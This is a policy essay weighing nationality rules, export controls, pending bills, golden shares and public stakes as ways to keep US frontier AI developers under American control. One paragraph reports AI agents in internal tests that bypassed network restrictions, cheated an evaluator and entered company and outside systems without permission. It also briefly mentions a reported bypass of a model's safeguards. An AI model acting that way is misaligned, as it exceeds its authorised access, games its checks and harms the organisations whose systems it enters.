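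Frontier developers decide when to release a model and who may use it, including armed forces. A foreign state that controlled a developer could deny the Pentagon access to the developer's models for its own reasons, or reserve scarce computing power for its own agencies in a crisis. A limit on the share of votes that foreigners can hold makes this much less likely.

A nationality rule would not guarantee that a developer cooperated with the government. Anthropic was under American control when it refused to lift its limits on military use for the Pentagon. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes that dispute as being over who draws the line between lawful, safe uses and those the state considers strategically necessary. A nationality rule can determine whether the company is American, but not who draws that line.

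Voting limits do much less to protect secrets. Larkfield's Japanese director would read the same board papers before and after the share exchange. Those papers might describe an unreleased model's abilities or a weakness in the company's security.

A nationality rule might also help a country's regulator hold its developers to account. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that control of an AI system requires someone who can spot trouble, object, halt the system and undo the decision, and who faces consequences for failing to act. An American founder who ignored a court order could lose a fortune and face prison, while a controlling shareholder in another country might lose only the investment.

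American officials can inspect a company in California regardless of who owns it, but a controlling foreign owner could move the next training run, the best researchers and eventually the company's legal home abroad. Requiring a developer to keep its main operations in the United States would address this risk directly, and limiting foreign owners' votes would make such a move harder.

The other attraction of a nationality rule is that it is predictable. Investors can know about a 25 per cent cap before they buy, but they struggle to predict how the US government will treat a frontier model. In August 2026 a group of senators asked the administration for the public process and standards it uses to restrict a model's release, its export or foreigners' access to it (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

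However, investors can predict only how the numerical part of the airline rule will apply, and Larkfield could satisfy that part by exchanging shares. The other part requires officials to judge who controls the airline, and Virgin America waited 17 months while they did so.

### Objections and replies

Critics of a nationality rule can point to how much money frontier developers need. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, say the cost of leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. Shutting out foreign investors could slow American developers or leave them dependent on a few American technology groups.

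A cap on votes would shut out very little of this money, because foreigners could still buy non-voting shares. The sums are also small beside the developers' valuations. Abu Dhabi's MGX closed its first fund at about $49 billion in July, Aroko reported. Spending all of it on OpenAI at the March valuation of $852 billion would have bought less than 6 per cent of the company.

The rule would restrict newer companies more. Suppose a start-up worth $2 billion needs $3 billion to train its first large model. If a Gulf fund provided the whole sum, it would own 60 per cent of the company. Under the 49 per cent ceiling that American airlines face, the start-up would have to raise at least $550 million from Americans. A nationality rule could therefore protect established developers from competition, much as the airline rule helped Virgin America's rivals delay its launch.

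A listed company such as Anthropic would have to find out the nationality of the people who buy its ordinary shares each day, and it would need the power to suspend shareholders' votes, as easyJet has.

Another objection is that suppliers and customers can influence a developer without owning shares. Amazon holds only non-voting stock in Anthropic, but its data centres are among those that run Anthropic's models. According to the Cairo Review, public reporting suggests that Amazon's cloud business warned officials in June about a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, one of Anthropic's newest models. The government then issued the order that led Anthropic to withdraw the model worldwide. The article suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI.

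Amazon is American, so no nationality rule would have applied to it. A foreign company that ran a large part of a developer's computing could gain influence like Amazon's. A control test can address this by covering contracts as well as shares, as the FOCI form does with its questions about debt and revenue. That would make the rule more effective but less predictable. A lighter rule would make developers report how much of their computing takes place in each foreign country and who can switch it off.

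Stealing a model's weights doesn't require shares either. Belfield (2024) reported in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company then met the third of five security levels on a RAND scale. The third level should be enough to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but resisting leading state hackers takes a higher one. Developers may have improved since 2024, but a foreign state that wants the weights may still find it cheaper to steal them than to buy 15 per cent of the company.

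Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers, a method known as distillation. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of doing this. These dangers are a reason to spend more on security, but an ownership rule could still help. An investor with a board seat learns the company's plans every few months and can try to change them, whereas a thief gets one copy of a model.

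American ownership is also a poor guide to safe conduct. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator, and broke into parts of the systems at OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its models had entered real organisations' systems without permission.

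Americans controlled both companies, so a nationality rule would have prevented none of this. Similarly, the nationality of an airline's owners doesn't show how well its planes are maintained, and governments inspect maintenance separately. It would be a mistake to relax those inspections because the owners were American.

Allies would have reason to resent an ownership cap that applied to all foreigners. When Anthropic withdrew its models in June, Woodward and Rogoyski write, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. Two countries control about nine-tenths of the computing power for frontier AI, so most states cannot build a substitute. Buying shares is one of the few ways those states can get a stake in the industry. A strict American rule would also be hard to reconcile with proposals such as Belfield's for a joint project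 by the United States and its allies to develop frontier models.

Other countries could retaliate against a nationality rule. Britain could demand British control of AI developers on its soil, which would threaten Google's ownership of DeepMind. Gulf states could withdraw their offers of land and electricity. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by exempting allies, as CFIUS partly does for four of them, or by restricting only named hostile states, as Congress did in the TikTok law. Some companies have already moved in this direction. SpaceX, which owns xAI, planned to keep Chinese investors out of its stock market listing, according to The Business Times' *China investors being shut out as some American AI firms, including SpaceX* (2026).

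The last objection is that the votes foreigners lose may go to a developer's founders. Suppose Larkfield's founders own 20 million of its shares, and the board gives each of those shares a second vote instead of asking the Japanese group to exchange any of its own. Larkfield now has 105 million votes, and the foreigners' 25 million make up 23.8 per cent, which meets the cap. The founders' share of the votes has risen from 23.5 to 38.1 per cent. The other American shareholders' share has fallen by more percentage points than the foreigners' share.

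Lawmakers could prevent this by letting companies meet the cap only by removing foreign votes. But a nationality rule could not undo the existing concentration of control. Elon Musk has most of the votes in SpaceX, and seven of Anthropic's founders decide how shareholders vote on three of its directors. Both arrangements would satisfy a rule requiring American control.

### The missing licence

An airline that fails a nationality test can lose its licence, but frontier AI developers need no licence to train or sell a model. If Congress required Americans to control them, it would also have to decide what happens to a developer that breaks the rule.

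The TikTok law shows that Congress can limit foreign ownership without a licensing system. It barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok, and a similar law could forbid cloud companies to serve a developer that foreigners control. But such a ban harms customers as well as owners, and presidents may hesitate to use it, as the five extensions of TikTok's deadline suggest. Under a licensing system, regulators can instead suspend a single activity or set a deadline for a change of ownership.

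President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, could at most be a voluntary substitute for a nationality rule. It directs the National Security Agency to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which AI systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit.

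The president could not lawfully have used the order to create a licence. Just Security pointed out that the order relies on no existing statute that would allow one, and courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. A developer that failed an ownership test could also decline to take part in a voluntary scheme.

The scheme may not be very voluntary in practice. The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives believe the government expects early access to their models. In December, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

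Officials could use the same informal pressure against foreign shareholders. They might delay a launch until a developer bought out a Gulf fund, without stating an ownership limit or giving a reason. An airline can at least read the orders in contested cases and go to court. An unpublished framework would therefore lack the predictability that is one of the better arguments for a nationality rule.

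### Whether export controls could do the job

The Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic was closer to a real licence, because the company needed permission before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the order's legal basis was shaky. In its letter, the department cited a rule on military intelligence work by users from particular countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order applied to foreigners of every nationality, and the department did not say in the letter what intelligence work the models would help with. It also cited a statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technology.

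It is unclear whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Someone who types a question into Fable never sees the model's weights or source code.

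The department could respond that distillation lets a user extract a model's technology from its answers. The Harvard essay argues that software raises the same problem. Skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the department's rules on foreigners inside the country do not cover that version. A legal technology company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the department withdrew it.

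Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the order as arbitrary, because officials had not followed a formal testing process or agreed thresholds for when a model is too dangerous. It also raised the concern that the government's quarrel with Anthropic made it hard for outsiders to tell whether the order was a safety measure or a political punishment.

Export controls are easier to apply to foreign investors than to customers. The essay's reasoning suggests that if Larkfield's Japanese director took home a copy of the model's weights, this would probably be a release of technology. The government could therefore require a licence before a foreign shareholder received weights or controlled source code.

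Export controls could not stop a foreign shareholder from voting, choosing directors or vetoing a budget. These rules count people as foreign if they are neither citizens nor lawful residents, and organisations as foreign if they are not incorporated in the United States. A Delaware company owned entirely by a Japanese group would not count as foreign. Export controls can therefore protect a developer's secrets, but they cannot keep the developer under American control.

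### The bills before Congress

Three bills would give the government firmer powers over frontier developers, but Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Bill | Main sponsors | How it would work |
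|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model; independent organisations test it |
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organisations test models, with no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators work inside companies; models must meet federal standards |

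The comparison lists no ownership condition for any of the bills. MONITOR would be the easiest to adapt, because Congress could add a requirement that companies applying for approval be controlled by US citizens.

The approval would apply to a model rather than to the company, as an airline's licence does, so Larkfield could win approval in March and sell control to a foreign group in April. This gap may be small in practice, since frontier developers release new models every few months and the new owner would soon have to apply again. But a developer that kept its best model for its own use would not need approval for it, because MONITOR requires approval only for release.

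The SAFE AI Act would cover that case, since its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally. They would also be in a good position to notice a foreign investor's staff in the laboratories. But the Commerce Secretary would block a release because it was dangerous, and foreign ownership alone might not count as a danger unless the bill said so.

SAFE is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. The sponsors presented its outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, a long time for an industry that raises tens of billions of dollars in a single funding round.

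A fourth bill, on chip exports, combines a licence requirement with an ownership limit. Exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips to hostile states. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *AI OVERWATCH Act*, certain "Trusted United States Persons" could be exempt, provided that no entity based mainly in such a state held more than 10 per cent of their beneficial ownership. The limit applies to each holder separately, so two Chinese companies with 9 per cent each would apparently not break it. The TikTok law, by contrast, adds such holdings together.

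An ownership condition on chips could hurt a developer badly, because every developer needs them. But export licences cover only chips that leave the country or change hands abroad. An exemption from licensing would matter to Larkfield if it were building a data centre in Abu Dhabi, but not if it kept all its computers in Texas.

Belfield's 2024 proposal would also cover chips used domestically. Governments would let a company accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier training run only if it submitted to safety oversight. Congress could add a condition on the nationality of whoever controls the company. The threat of withholding chips would carry weight because a developer needs new ones every year, and regulators could refuse the next delivery without switching off the models that customers already use. Such a system would also give officials great power over a handful of companies,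 so the law would need clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court. A licence for software that produces text would probably face a free-speech challenge.

### Conditions on access

The defence rules offer another way to deal with foreign investors. According to the Cairo Review, the United States is more likely to treat its AI developers like defence contractors than to take them over. They would remain private, but with security clearances, compulsory reporting and a duty to serve the government first in a crisis.

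For Larkfield, this would mean a security agreement instead of a limit on shares. The Japanese group would keep its 15 million shares and all its votes. Its director would join discussions of prices, hiring budgets and new offices but leave before the board turned to model weights, unreleased systems or security flaws. At least one independent American would sit on the board, and a committee of cleared directors would supervise the arrangement.

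This protects secrets far better than a voting cap does, and it costs the company no capital. Supervision should also be easier than in the defence industry, where officials handle thousands of FOCI cases a year. Belfield thought governments could concentrate on five to ten frontier developers.

The main burden would fall on staff. A radar factory can keep foreign employees out of one building, but an AI developer's sensitive and ordinary work often involve the same code and people. If officials applied defence rules to all of Larkfield, it might have to take some of its best researchers off their projects. Officials could reduce the damage by restricting access to the weights of the most capable models and leaving most research open to foreign staff.

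Companies accept FOCI agreements because they want classified work. A developer that sold only to consumers could refuse one, so Congress would still have to pass a statute to impose conditions on every developer.

### A golden share

A government can also keep vetoes for itself, as the US government did with US Steel. A golden share in Larkfield could let the government stop the company from moving its headquarters or legal home abroad, transferring a frontier model's weights to another country, or selling control to a buyer backed by a foreign state. Foreign investors could still hold any number of ordinary shares.

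Officials obtained the US Steel share because Nippon Steel needed their permission to buy the company. Larkfield is not for sale, so the government would have nothing to offer in exchange for a share unless Larkfield wanted a contract, a permit or money.

Giving the government a long list of vetoes would be dangerous. If it had held a veto over Anthropic's business policies in early 2026, it might have used it to remove the limits on military use without persuading the company or a judge. Officials used the US Steel share to save jobs at a single plant, so they might not limit their use of vetoes over AI developers to national security either.

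The Cairo Review warns that each increase in Washington's leverage over American models makes open-source alternatives, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive because users see them as less exposed to sudden American intervention. A golden share limited to relocation, weights and the sale of control would worry foreign customers less than one that covered what the models may output or who may use them.

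### Public stakes in AI developers

In 2026 politicians and companies also discussed giving the public shares in AI developers. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that President Trump confirmed the idea on 5 June, speaking of pieces that "could be given to the American public" and of Americans becoming partners with the companies. Officials had not settled how large the stakes would be. Under one version, OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that paid dividends to American households.

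Senator Bernie Sanders had gone much further that week. His bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would give the government 50 per cent of the voting shares in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware.

In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake, worth about $42.6 billion at the March valuation. OpenAI wanted other developers to give similar stakes, but none had agreed. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* described the talks as very preliminary and said a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

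The US government has a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel, which it acquired in August 2025. It converted $8.9 billion of grants that it had promised but not yet paid, so it needed no new money or legislation, according to Better Than Random's *Wind of change*. The shares give the government no board seat and no votes. This method would be hard to repeat with frontier developers, which have no comparable grants to convert.

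A 5 per cent public stake without votes would not affect control of Larkfield, because foreigners would still hold 25 million of the 85 million votes. Even if the new shares carried votes, the foreign share of votes would fall only from 29.4 to 27.7 per cent, still above the airline cap.

Sanders's plan would work like a nationality rule. If Larkfield issued 85 million new voting shares to the government, foreigners would have 25 million votes out of 170 million, or 14.7 per cent. No foreign investor could win control by buying out the private American shareholders, because the government would hold half the votes. The government could also block any decision that needed a majority, so one domestic holder would have even more power than the founders gained in the earlier example.

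A government stake of any size would create a conflict of interest, because the government may need to stop the company's products. Axios made this point while the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. If holding back a model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a 5 per cent public stake would lose more than $4 billion. Some investors told Axios that the offer of a stake looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favour with the administration.

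Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, supports limited public stakes but wants strict separation between the shareholder and the regulator. A separate fund would hold the shares, the law would cap or suspend their voting rights, and any directors would be independent. The companies would get no protection from competition law, liability or safety rules, and no promise of a rescue if they failed.

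Those safeguards would reduce the conflict, but they would also remove any influence the public stake gave Washington over a developer's foreign shareholders. A passive fund could not outvote the Japanese group at Larkfield, keep the group's director out of a meeting or stop the company from moving abroad.
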